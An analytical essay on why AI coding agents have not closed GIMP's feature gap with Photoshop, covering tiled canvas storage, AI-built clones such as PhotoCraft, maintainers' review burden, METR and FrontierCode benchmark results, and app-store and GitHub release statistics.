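To draw a brush stroke, a paint program stamps a small picture of the brush tip along the path of the pen, so close together that the stamps merge into a line. For each stamp, it has to read the pixels underneath, mix them with the brush colour according to the pen's pressure, and write the result back. It then combines the changed layer with all the others to produce the picture on the screen.

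The canvas in the survey is 8,192 × 8,192 pixels, or about 67 million in total. A program that stores red, green, blue and transparency at 16 bits each needs 8 bytes per pixel, so a single layer takes 537 megabytes. A layer of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, about the size of an ordinary screen, takes 17 megabytes.

For painting to look smooth, the program should update the screen about 60 times a second, which leaves 17 milliseconds for each update. Suppose a computer can copy 20 gigabytes of memory in a second. Copying the small layer takes less than a millisecond, and copying the large one takes 27 milliseconds. A program that copies the whole layer at every update will therefore feel smooth on a small test picture and lag on the large one. The pixels will be right in both cases, so a test that only compares pixels won't catch the fault.

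The usual solution is to divide each layer into *tiles*, small squares that the program stores and updates separately. With tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, the large canvas has 1,024 of them. A stamp from a brush 500 pixels wide touches at most nine, so the program updates under 5 megabytes and leaves the other 532 unchanged. Tiling also saves memory, since empty tiles need no storage.

Tiles only partly solve the problem. On a larger canvas, an artist needs a larger brush to make a mark that looks the same size, and a brush twice as wide covers four times as many pixels with every stamp. If a layer above has a blur filter, a change to one tile also affects its neighbours, so the program has to recompute those too. To keep up, many programs send tiles to the graphics card, which has its own memory. They then have to decide which tiles to keep there and avoid waiting while the others move back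 and forth.

Undo has a similar problem. The simplest method is to save a copy of the layer before each stroke, but 50 saved steps on the large canvas would take 27 gigabytes, more memory than many computers have. With tiles, the program only has to save the old versions of the tiles that a stroke changes. If each stroke crosses 40 tiles, that is 21 megabytes per stroke, or about one gigabyte for 50 strokes. But blurring the whole layer changes all 1,024 tiles, and the program has to compress the old versions or move them to disk. One would expect freezes like those in the survey from a program that does this work while the user waits, or that copies whole layers.

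Programmers have to choose this structure early, because almost everything in an image editor reads or writes pixels. If an agent writes 200 filters and tools that each treat a layer as one continuous block of memory, anyone who later introduces tiles has to change all 200. GIMP's move to GEGL was a slow change of this kind. Agents might make such a change much faster, since they can check each filter's new output against its old output.

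GIMP has stored its images in tiles since the 1990s, and its code and Krita's are public, so the models have very likely trained on working examples of these methods. Speed is also easy to test. Anyone could have an agent replay a recorded stroke on a 100-megapixel canvas and fail any version that took more than 17 milliseconds per update. It therefore seems more likely that the clones are slow because nobody wrote such a test in the first week than because agents can't make them faster. A sceptic can answer that a superhuman engineer would have thought of large canvases without being asked, which is a good answer on the wider reading of "superhuman".

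Hermes goes further and argues that no model can build a good brush engine, because such an engine consists of thousands of small decisions that people made after photographers complained. A survey of projects that are only a few weeks old can't support that claim. Some of those decisions, such as how strongly a stroke should respond to a light touch, depend on what artists like, but decisions about memory and speed mostly have measurable answers.

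#### Most users never need it

Programmers on Hacker News replied to the survey that most people who use Photoshop do not pay for it because of its brushes. One pointed out that Photoshop takes thirty seconds to start, while one of the clones takes about one second. Someone who opens the program five times a day to crop a picture would notice the delay but might never notice a slow brush.

The sizes of ordinary pictures support the reply. A 24-megapixel photograph, typical of a good camera, has about a third as many pixels as the canvas on which the clones began to struggle. Malo and colleagues also argue that image editors should be compared on the work a customer does. An organisation that uses an image editor only for cropping, removing backgrounds and exporting files can replace it with a tool that does those things well, even if the tool lacks many other features. For such a user, PhotoCraft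 may already be as good as Photoshop.

But these users already had free alternatives. GIMP had been able to crop pictures for decades, and Affinity had been free on Windows and the Mac for a year. The professionals who keep paying Adobe are more likely to need huge canvases and dependable PSD files, or to work with somebody who does, so the clones closed the gap mainly for people who needed Photoshop least.

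They did add one thing that GIMP lacks, a Photoshop-like interface. PhotoCraft deliberately reproduces Photoshop's menus, shortcuts and panel arrangement, and its developers promise that "If you know Photoshop, you already know PhotoCraft". GIMP users get something similar only from PhotoGimp, which outsiders made. Copying Adobe's layout takes much less work than inventing a good one, which requires a designer and a lot of watching people work, and agents did the copying within days. An agent could close this part of the gap as soon as somebody was willing to imitate Photoshop openly.

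Download counts are a poor measure of how many people benefited. Malo and colleagues counted 4.1 million downloads by mid-October, and ArtCraft claimed about 1.7 million a day in November, but both counts include automatic updates, and neither measures how many people opened PhotoCraft a second time. ArtCraft's launcher keeps every installed program up to date, so 100,000 people with all 17 programs would produce 1.7 million downloads on any day when each program had a new version.

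### The dispute over copying

Some people accused Thomas of piracy, and others warned that it was unsafe to install so much new code from a stranger. ArtCraft answers the piracy charge by saying that PhotoCraft is a *clean-room* reimplementation. Traditionally, one group of engineers studies a product and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the product's code, builds a new one from that description. PhotoCraft's rules apply this method to agents, so an agent that operates Photoshop may only describe its behaviour, and an agent that writes code may not operate Photoshop.

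Mandel and colleagues write that American copyright and trade-secret law broadly permits people to study a product and build their own, but they see two legal risks. Adobe's terms of use forbid reverse engineering, so anyone who ran Photoshop to describe it may have broken a contract. It is also unclear whether a model trained on unknown data can ever be "clean". Photoshop's current code is closed, so the model is more likely to have learned from the code of GIMP and Krita, whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Malo and colleagues add that the public record does not show that ArtCraft's agents followed the clean-room rules.

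The dispute matters to the GIMP argument mostly because it could create a new constraint. If a court decided that agents may not learn a program's behaviour by operating it, projects like PhotoCraft would lose their main specification, and free programs could continue to lag behind Photoshop for legal reasons unrelated to coding. Companies may also hesitate to install a working program if its legal position is uncertain.

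### Why nobody spent the effort on GIMP

GIMP's developers refuse AI-written code, so ArtCraft's contributors could not have sent their work there. But they could have forked GIMP and inherited much of what the clones lacked, including tiles, a working undo history, colour management and decades of fixes for odd files. PhotoCraft had adjustment layers and a familiar layout almost from the start, both weak areas in GIMP. A fork that kept GIMP's core and changed the rest might well have been the better program by December for a professional with large files.

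There were still good reasons to start from scratch. A new program does not have to support GIMP's old plug-ins and project files, and giving GIMP a Photoshop layout would have meant changing much of its code anyway. Thomas also wanted replacements for seven Adobe programs, and GIMP would have helped with only one. A company also has more freedom to license code it writes itself than code built on GIMP's.

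Publicity probably mattered as well. In *So all software is free as in money now?*, Duggan (2026) describes getting a text message from a friend late one night in October that read "someone has made the Adobe Suite with AI and it's free". Duggan didn't believe it at first. A better PSD importer for GIMP would hardly have prompted such a message. The attention also brought contributors. Outside contributions to ArtCraft rose only slightly when programmers discussed it on forums, then tripled within four days in October after Ars Technica, Gizmodo and other outlets had covered it. In the suite's first 12 days of public development, 876 outsiders proposed changes to its code.

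A casual contributor with a coding agent therefore had an easy choice between a famous new project that welcomed AI code and an old one that banned it. Agents also make starting again more attractive in general. The main argument for improving an existing program used to be the years of work already in it. When agents can reproduce much of that work in weeks, people have less reason to put up with an old project's structure or rules. They may underestimate how much of the work went into fixing faults that appear only when someone opens a large file.

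Nearly all of this AI-driven change in image editing happened outside GIMP. GIMP's November release brought bug fixes and small improvements, while a program that was not public before the end of September reached about three-quarters of the range of Photoshop's features. Smith suggested in Tedium that other open-source projects could learn from the techniques ArtCraft's developers settle on. GIMP's developers can read PhotoCraft's code for ideas, but under their current rule they could not merge the parts that agents wrote, which include almost all of the original program.

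## What happens when AI-written code reaches a maintainer

If GIMP's developers dropped their ban on AI-written code, a person, often a volunteer, would still have to read every change before it went into the program.

A pull request shows each line that a contributor wants to add or remove. The project's servers normally build the program with the change, run the existing tests and check the formatting. A maintainer then reads the change and asks for revisions, and the contributor makes them. They repeat this until the maintainer merges the change or one of them gives up.

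Much of what the maintainer looks for has no effect on whether the tests pass. Suppose someone sends GIMP a new filter that reads and writes pixels directly instead of going through GEGL. It could produce the right picture, but users couldn't edit the filter after applying it, and whoever next changed how GIMP stores pixels would have to find the filter and rewrite it separately. The maintainer also checks whether the change touches unrelated files and whether a stranger could understand it from the documentation in five years.

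In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked models to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The text on the screen was the same either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The task's rules count this as a reason to reject the model's code.

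A maintainer who merges a change also has to look after it, since the contributor may never come back. AI agents seem to have made this work harder. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 568 open-source projects that had started to receive pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring of 2025, with similar projects. After the agents arrived, a standard score for how hard code is to follow rose by about 35%, and warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 18%. Commits also rose by 36% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. Projects that already used AI in their code editors got only a brief boost, but their code's difficulty score rose just as much. Some of that increase began before the agents arrived, so the true effect may be smaller.

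### Why cheap code can raise the cost of review

Before coding agents, writing a change usually took much longer than reading it. Someone who spent a weekend on one probably cared about the result and could answer questions about it, so maintainers had fewer careless changes to weed out. A contributor with an agent can now produce a plausible change in minutes without understanding the program.

Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for review and each pull request takes half an hour, so the maintainer can review ten. If ten arrive and six are good, the project gets six improvements. Now suppose agents raise the number of pull requests to forty, of which ten are good. The maintainer can still review only ten and, unless the good ones are easy to spot, will find two or three of them. The number of good changes submitted has risen by two-thirds, but the number merged has fallen by at least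 half.

Real maintainers can do better than this by first reviewing code from people whose earlier work was good. But that makes it harder for newcomers to get any attention, and a project like GIMP needs newcomers because its skilled developers keep leaving. Many newcomers also learn the program through review. A contributor who pastes the maintainer's comments into an agent and sends back the result may learn very little from the half-hour the maintainer spent on the review.

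### METR's trials with working developers

AI-written code could still be worthwhile if it saved developers enough time elsewhere. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tried to measure this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from mature projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now well out of date.

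The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted larger savings than the developers had.

These were difficult conditions for the AI tools. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average, so they probably needed little help navigating the code. The measured time included the developers' revisions after review but not the hours reviewers spent reading, so the trial can't show whether AI made review take longer. The developers' own impressions were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points, and this finding has held up best. It is a reason for caution about programmers' reports of working five or ten times faster.

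METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

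METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

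Holding back even one task can hide a large time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

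### Passing the tests and passing review

In August 2025, METR looked more directly at what a maintainer would have to do with an agent's work. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. Maintainers had already done these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them. METR hid the tests from the agent and then used them to check its work.

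The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Every one had at least three of these five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
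| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

The four changes that passed the tests are too few for exact comparisons, but they were about as badly documented and formatted as the rest. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's changes fit to merge. For changes that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developer needed for the whole task. A maintainer who ran the agent might therefore still save time, if reading its code took less than the remaining two-thirds of that time. A maintainer who received the same change from a stranger would have to make or explain the repairs without having asked for the change.

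METR's staff don't maintain those projects, so for a larger comparison METR (2026) hired four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three widely used Python projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether good work was failing the tests.

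The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

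The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed but was badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality. METR doesn't think the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would have read the objections and tried again.

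This may be why agents have done much better in ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. The people who submitted these requests had presumably read the code first and could revise it. They had also chosen which tasks to give the agent.

### FrontierCode 2.0

For agents of late 2026, the best measure of this kind is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October. More than 20 open-source developers based its tasks on projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions are short and leave out much of what a regular contributor would know, so the agent has to work out the rest from the code.

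Each task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, requirements a change must meet or the maintainer would refuse it outright, such as not breaking another function or altering far more code than necessary. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, because tests that pass there can't be testing for the fault. Ordinary tests check what the program does, and another AI model judges some aspects of style.

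The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Tasks are also larger than in version 1.1, and the model solutions change 89% more lines on average.

At the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the Chinese open model Kimi K3 17.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Since no change can score more than 100%, that average means at least 49.1% of Fable's changes cleared every blocker. The share is probably higher, because few changes will also have met every lesser criterion.

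So up to half of the changes from one of the strongest public models still had a fault that would lead a maintainer to reject them. This is better evidence about agents' judgement than any feature missing from GIMP, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's time, money or attitude to AI. The test is also demanding, because the tasks were chosen to be hard and, as in METR's studies, the agent had no chance to respond to objections.

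More compute did not always help. Franzen reports that Fable's highest effort setting cost $44.70 per task but scored lower than the setting below it. In MirrorCode, the agent could use failing tests to see that it had more work to do, but no test fails when the fault is a clumsy design.

At a lower setting, Fable cost $6.72 per task, so a well-meaning sponsor with $1,000 could send a project about 149 changes. If each took half an hour to review, a maintainer would need over 74 hours, nearly two weeks of full-time work, and paying someone for that time would cost more than the $1,000 spent writing the changes.

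### How projects responded

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is built into a vast number of devices. It used to run a *bug bounty*, paying outsiders who found security holes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions wasted the team's time and were of a kind that AI had made easy to produce, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess.

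The Linux news site LWN reports that curl first added a question asking people whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and after that nobody admitted it. Banning offenders didn't work because they could open a new account the next day, and ridiculing them in public helped only somewhat. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

A reward makes the problem worse than it is for pull requests. Suppose a report takes five minutes to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. Each report is then worth $10 on average to the sender, or $120 an hour, while curl's developers have to refute 99 false reports for each real one. Without the reward, the sender has much less reason to try. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* also mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, and the project works with companies that make AI tools for analysing code. Its developers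 objected to strangers who sent reports without checking them.

Others, such as Loupe and Krita, have refused AI code entirely. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. It banned AI code in June 2025 because its developers thought nobody could honestly certify a model's output while the copyright questions remained open. A ban shuts out good AI code as well as bad, but a maintainer can apply it without reading much of the code.

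Ladybird lets only its maintainers change the code, instead of restricting the use of AI tools. This makes sense if code is easy to write with AI. An outsider's AI-written change gives Ladybird's developers little that they couldn't get by running an agent themselves, and they would know exactly what they had asked it to do. A clear description of the bug would be more useful to them than the code.

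ArtCraft, by contrast, welcomed AI code from anyone. At the peak in October, its programs received about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about sixteen people a full working day, so much of the code was presumably added with little human review. Review was therefore less of an obstacle for PhotoCraft than for almost any other image editor, yet PhotoCraft was still far from ready for professional use in late November. A shortage of maintainers' time may be what holds back agents at Ladybird, but it can't explain the whole gap between PhotoCraft and Photoshop.

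### Could agents do the reviewing?

Agents that can write code can perhaps also review it, which would end the shortage of maintainers along with the shortage of programmers. There is some evidence that they can. While Cognition was preparing the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark, one of its agents found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. A person confirmed the hole, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. In 80% of the benchmark's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and checks by people and by AI had often found rare cases that the original handled badly.

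Human review isn't a very high standard to beat. The four maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. An AI reviewer would at least not get tired, and it could read every file a change might affect.

The success of AI graders in FrontierCode is limited evidence that AI can review ordinary pull requests. Those graders check a change against a list of criteria, after a maintainer has spent many hours deciding what to include and which faults matter most. Ordinary pull requests have no such list. Automatic tests don't settle whether a change is good, since OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request can reject a good solution merely because it differs from the original. An AI reviewer would have to work out for itself what the project wants, and judging by the FrontierCode scores, agents still often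 get this wrong when they write code. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may also overlook the same things.

Even an imperfect AI reviewer could save a maintainer a lot of time as a first filter. Suppose that half of 100 incoming changes are good, and that the AI stops 80% of the bad ones and mistakenly stops 10% of the good ones. The maintainer then receives 55 changes, of which 45 are good, and reads about 1.2 changes for each one merged instead of two. As long as a person reads every change before it is merged, that ratio can't fall below one, so even a perfect filter would only double the pace in this example.

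To go much faster, the maintainer would have to merge changes without reading them. In the same example, 10 of the 55 merged changes (18%) would be bad. Ladybird's developers accepted a similar risk with their Rust port, but they had tens of thousands of tests to compare the new code with the old, and no such comparison exists for a new text tool in GIMP.

In its August 2025 comparison, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that bad structure and thin documentation will matter less once agents maintain the code. Agents read quickly and don't get bored, but METR reasoned that good structure and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a large program. If so, the rise in complexity that Agarwal and colleagues measured would slow agents down too, and somebody would have to pay for the extra time.

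Some of a maintainer's work would remain even if agents became excellent reviewers. Many projects ask each contributor to sign a statement that they have the right to submit the code, and a contributor who lies can be held responsible. The Linux kernel's rules allow people to use coding assistants, but only a human can sign the statement. Someone also has to decide whether a feature belongs in the program. GIMP's team may not want another option in the menus, even if an agent has rightly judged the change to be correct and well written.

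Maintainers can trust the wrong person. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a small compression program found on most Linux systems, had hidden a back door in it after more than two years of useful work. The contributor had earned the right to merge changes by being patient and helpful to an exhausted maintainer. AI agents make that kind of record much easier to build, so projects have more reason to find out who is behind a contribution.

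A fork of GIMP could let agents write, review and merge all its code. Photographers would have to decide whether to trust it with their files. The AI-built Photoshop clones sometimes damaged files when saving them, and a professional who loses a client's work that way will want a person to complain to.

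## From code written to software used: GitHub and the app stores

GIMP's ban on AI-written code explains why agents haven't changed GIMP, but most software has no such ban. Anyone can publish a phone app or a game without persuading a maintainer, so if agents had made programmers ten times as productive, there should have been a surge of new programs in the stores. Mike Judge made this argument in September 2025 in *Where's the Shovelware?*, whose title refers to software produced in bulk with little care. Judge wrote that there should already have been "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the largest shop for PC games.

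Judge was an early and happy user of AI coding tools until METR's first trial found that they slowed experienced developers down. He then ran a similar test on himself. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but he had done too few tasks to rule out chance. He reasoned that a doubling of his speed would have shown up even in such a small sample.

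Judge also charted new apps in Apple's and Google's stores, new games on Steam, domain registrations and new public projects on GitHub. The lines were "flat at best", and he concluded, "Nobody is shipping more than before."

Within a week, Searls replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of this data stopped around March or April 2025, just when agents were becoming useful, and that few people had started using them even by late summer. One manager told Searls that a team with unlimited access to Anthropic's models had not used them once in August. Searls had also just used an agent to make a small program with about three hours of attention. The program would not have existed otherwise, because writing it by hand would have taken weeks.

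Searls was right about the dates. The small program is weaker evidence, because Judge was asking about the output of many developers, and we can't infer that from one person's good week.

### The same series a year later

For some time Steam's figures seemed to support Judge. SteamDB, an independent tracker, counted 18,515 new games in 2024 and 21,404 in 2025, according to 3DM's *steam上半年发布游戏已超1.2万 连续7年刷新记录* (2026). The 16% increase was about half the previous year's rate. By 3 July 2026, the 2026 count was 27% higher than the 2025 count had been on the same date, but growth was still slower than in 2024, before agents were of much use.

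Monthly releases on Steam then rose from 2,887 in September 2026 to 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, according to SteamDB counts cited in Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). More games came out that November than in all of 2016. Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026) puts the year's total by 5 December at 30,527, up 44% on 2025. The marketing blog How To Market A Game had earlier dismissed the idea of an AI flood because a real one would have meant 40,000 games in 2025. If November's pace lasted, Steam would release about 63,000 games a year.

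Much of the increase seems to involve AI in some way. Steam asks developers to disclose their use of generative AI, and 41% of 2026 releases did so, compared with 20% in 2025, according to GaugeDB's *Steam Replay 2026 Recap*. GaugeDB's own catalogue had 33,368 new games by 4 December, up from 19,740 by the same date a year earlier. Those shares imply that games disclosing AI rose from about 3,900 to 13,700 and all others from about 15,800 to 19,700, so games with disclosures account for roughly 70% of the growth. But a disclosure doesn't show that AI wrote any code. When PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* looked at 120 games with disclosures from one week in June, a surprising number had used AI for music and artwork.

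Apple's store changed earlier. New iOS apps grew 24% in 2025 after three roughly flat years, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*. The rise was steepest at the end of the year, with December's count 60% higher than a year earlier. Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026) quotes estimates of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the number in the first half of 2025.

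Birchtree adds that people released 1.1 million new apps in 2016, long before coding agents. TechSpot (2026) puts the 2016 record at 890,000. By either figure, new App Store releases have only returned to about their level of ten years ago. TechSpot also reports that professional developers produced the earlier boom, whereas people with little or no coding experience are behind most of this one. If so, the doubling shows that far more people can now make an app, rather than that experts are working twice as fast.

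*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked several stores month by month, and *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) did the same for PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

| New each month | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| iOS apps | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Android apps | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (mid-2026) |
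| Chrome extensions | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| Python packages | About 13,000 (March 2025) | Over 25,000 (March 2026) |
| Steam games | 2,887 (September 2026) | 5,253 (November 2026) |

The Android figures are the hardest to interpret. Google's store took in more than 120,000 new apps a month in 2020, and Google itself caused part of the later fall. Naavik's *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here?* reports that in 2023 Google began requiring new developers to provide a business verification number and new personal account holders to run a trial with at least 20 testers. There has been no rise on SourceForge, an old site for desktop software.

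The Python figures show how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date. In March 2026 Gallagher and Dimmendaal reported no general surge in new packages, but in April they added a note that March's count was nearly double the previous year's. They also found that frequent updates were concentrated in popular packages about AI, which had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while popular packages on other subjects stayed at about ten. This may be because people who build AI tools are better at using them, or because investors are paying for more work on AI, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

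On GitHub, Demirer and colleagues found that both merged pull requests and new public projects rose above their earlier trends around the start of 2025. Judge's claim that nobody was shipping more is therefore now false for most of the series he used. His doubt about tenfold productivity has held up better, since most of these counts have roughly doubled. The counts also give reason for caution about premise 6 of the GIMP argument. Searls dates the first really useful agents to the spring of 2025, but Steam's count didn't clearly rise above its earlier trend until the autumn of 2026. In July 2026, someone could still have plausibly used Steam's count to argue that agents were weak, but by November the data no longer supported that argument.

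### Following developers from code to release

Totals like these depend on how many people are programming and what they hope to earn, as well as on their tools. Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring the tools' effect by following more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They combined public records with confidential Microsoft data on GitHub Copilot use, and compared three generations of tools. *Autocomplete*, from 2022, suggests code as a person types. *Interactive agents*, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. *Autonomous agents*, from May 2025, work on a task alone and return a pull request.

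The researchers used a *matched event study*. For a developer who first used an agent on 10 June 2025, for example, they looked for someone who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had similar activity over the preceding twelve weeks. They measured how much each person's weekly output changed from that person's earlier average, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the tool. Comparing with 2024 avoids the risk that a comparison developer from 2025 was privately using an agent. The main results come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people often use a new tool intensively at first and then settle down.

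| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

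Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The cumulative increase was about 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with all three. With all three, the number of projects rose by about 50% and the number of releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes for its users, by about 30%, while these developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code as before.

The fall from 180% to 30% somewhat overstates the loss. The researchers did not estimate a separate effect of autonomous agents on releases, so a fairer comparison excludes those agents from both figures, giving a fall from about 145% to 30%. The sums also combine effects measured on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The researchers did not follow anyone from no AI to all three tools.

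#### Did the tools cause the increase?

People often adopt a new tool just before a big project, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that soon disappeared. Adopters of Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any computer, ended up about 23% more active. Docker itself may have caused part of that increase, but even a bias of the full 23% would be much too small to explain 109%. The two groups had also been moving in parallel before adoption. The autocomplete result roughly agrees with earlier field experiments, which found a gain of about 26%.

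The study is still weaker than a randomised trial. Anything else that made programmers busier in late 2025 than in late 2024 would be mistaken for an effect of AI. The adopters also chose their own tools, and the estimates differ between products. Interactive use of Claude Code was associated with a 199% rise in commits and a 29% rise in releases, compared with 43% and about 1% for GitHub's interactive agent. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or it may have attracted better programmers.

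The percentages are also averages of each person's own change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from interactive agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%. In a project like GIMP, where a few people do most of the work, 62% is probably the better guide.

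A more serious weakness for studying feature gaps is that the release count ignores what each release contains. The researchers counted how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, so GIMP 3.2, with link layers and vector layers, would count the same as the bug fixes in 3.2.8. If agents helped a team put three times as many features into each version on the same schedule, the measure would show no change. It also covers only people who had already published something in the weeks before adoption, so it leaves out everyone whose first release came with an agent's help. The true effect on software that reaches users could easily be larger than 30%.

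The study also covers only older tools. Everyone in it had adopted theirs by December 2025, and the records end in March 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Nobody in the sample had used the models that were later used to build PhotoCraft or fill in Ladybird's missing functions. The study is therefore good evidence that code far outpaced releases in 2025, but only weak evidence about the size of the gap a year later.

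### New apps and their users

A new app may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch, counting ratings in Apple's store and downloads for Android and Chrome. The number of new apps had risen moderately across the stores, but the total use of each month's new apps had not risen in any of them. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

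The researchers conclude from these shares that the extra apps did not give users programs that suited them better. This overstates the case a little, because a smaller share of a larger number can still be more apps. If Apple's store went from 50,000 new apps a month to 100,000, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from about 10,500 to 14,000. Total ratings stayed flat, so this is not a large gain for users, but more apps found some audience than before.

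Steam shows the same pattern. Of the games released there in 2025, 608 reached 1,000 reviews, according to *A terrifying 20,282 games were released on Steam in 2025*, a headline that Agent_Karyo reposted. GaugeDB counts 856 such games for 2026 by early December. Their share of all releases fell from 3.0% to 2.6%, but their number rose by about 40%. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two sources count games differently, and games from November have had little time to collect reviews. Steam's peak number of simultaneous users grew by only 5%, so the new games are mostly competing for the same players.

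Many games had almost no players even before the latest surge. Jacobs (2025), in *Nearly half of the 19,000 games released on Steam this year*, reported that 9,327 of 19,112 games had fewer than ten reviews and that 2,229 had none. Steam also limits how widely it shows games that sell poorly. According to Aftermath, Chris Zukowski analyzed 75 games in Steam's recommendation queue and found that most received about 25,000 views over their first two days. Steam then showed the ones that sold well to more people and cut back the others. Games that very few people had wishlisted before launch didn't get even the first 25,000 views.

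Low use could mean that the new apps are poor, or that users aren't finding the good ones among so many, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also don't count software that people make for themselves or their own company, which may be a large part of what agents produce. Someone who builds a tool to replace a subscription has no reason to put it in a store.

If new apps fail because they are poor, a GIMP fork that agents made excellent would find users. If they fail because nobody notices them, even an excellent fork might fail, although PhotoCraft shows that a free copy of a famous program can get plenty of attention.

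### An elasticity of 0.25

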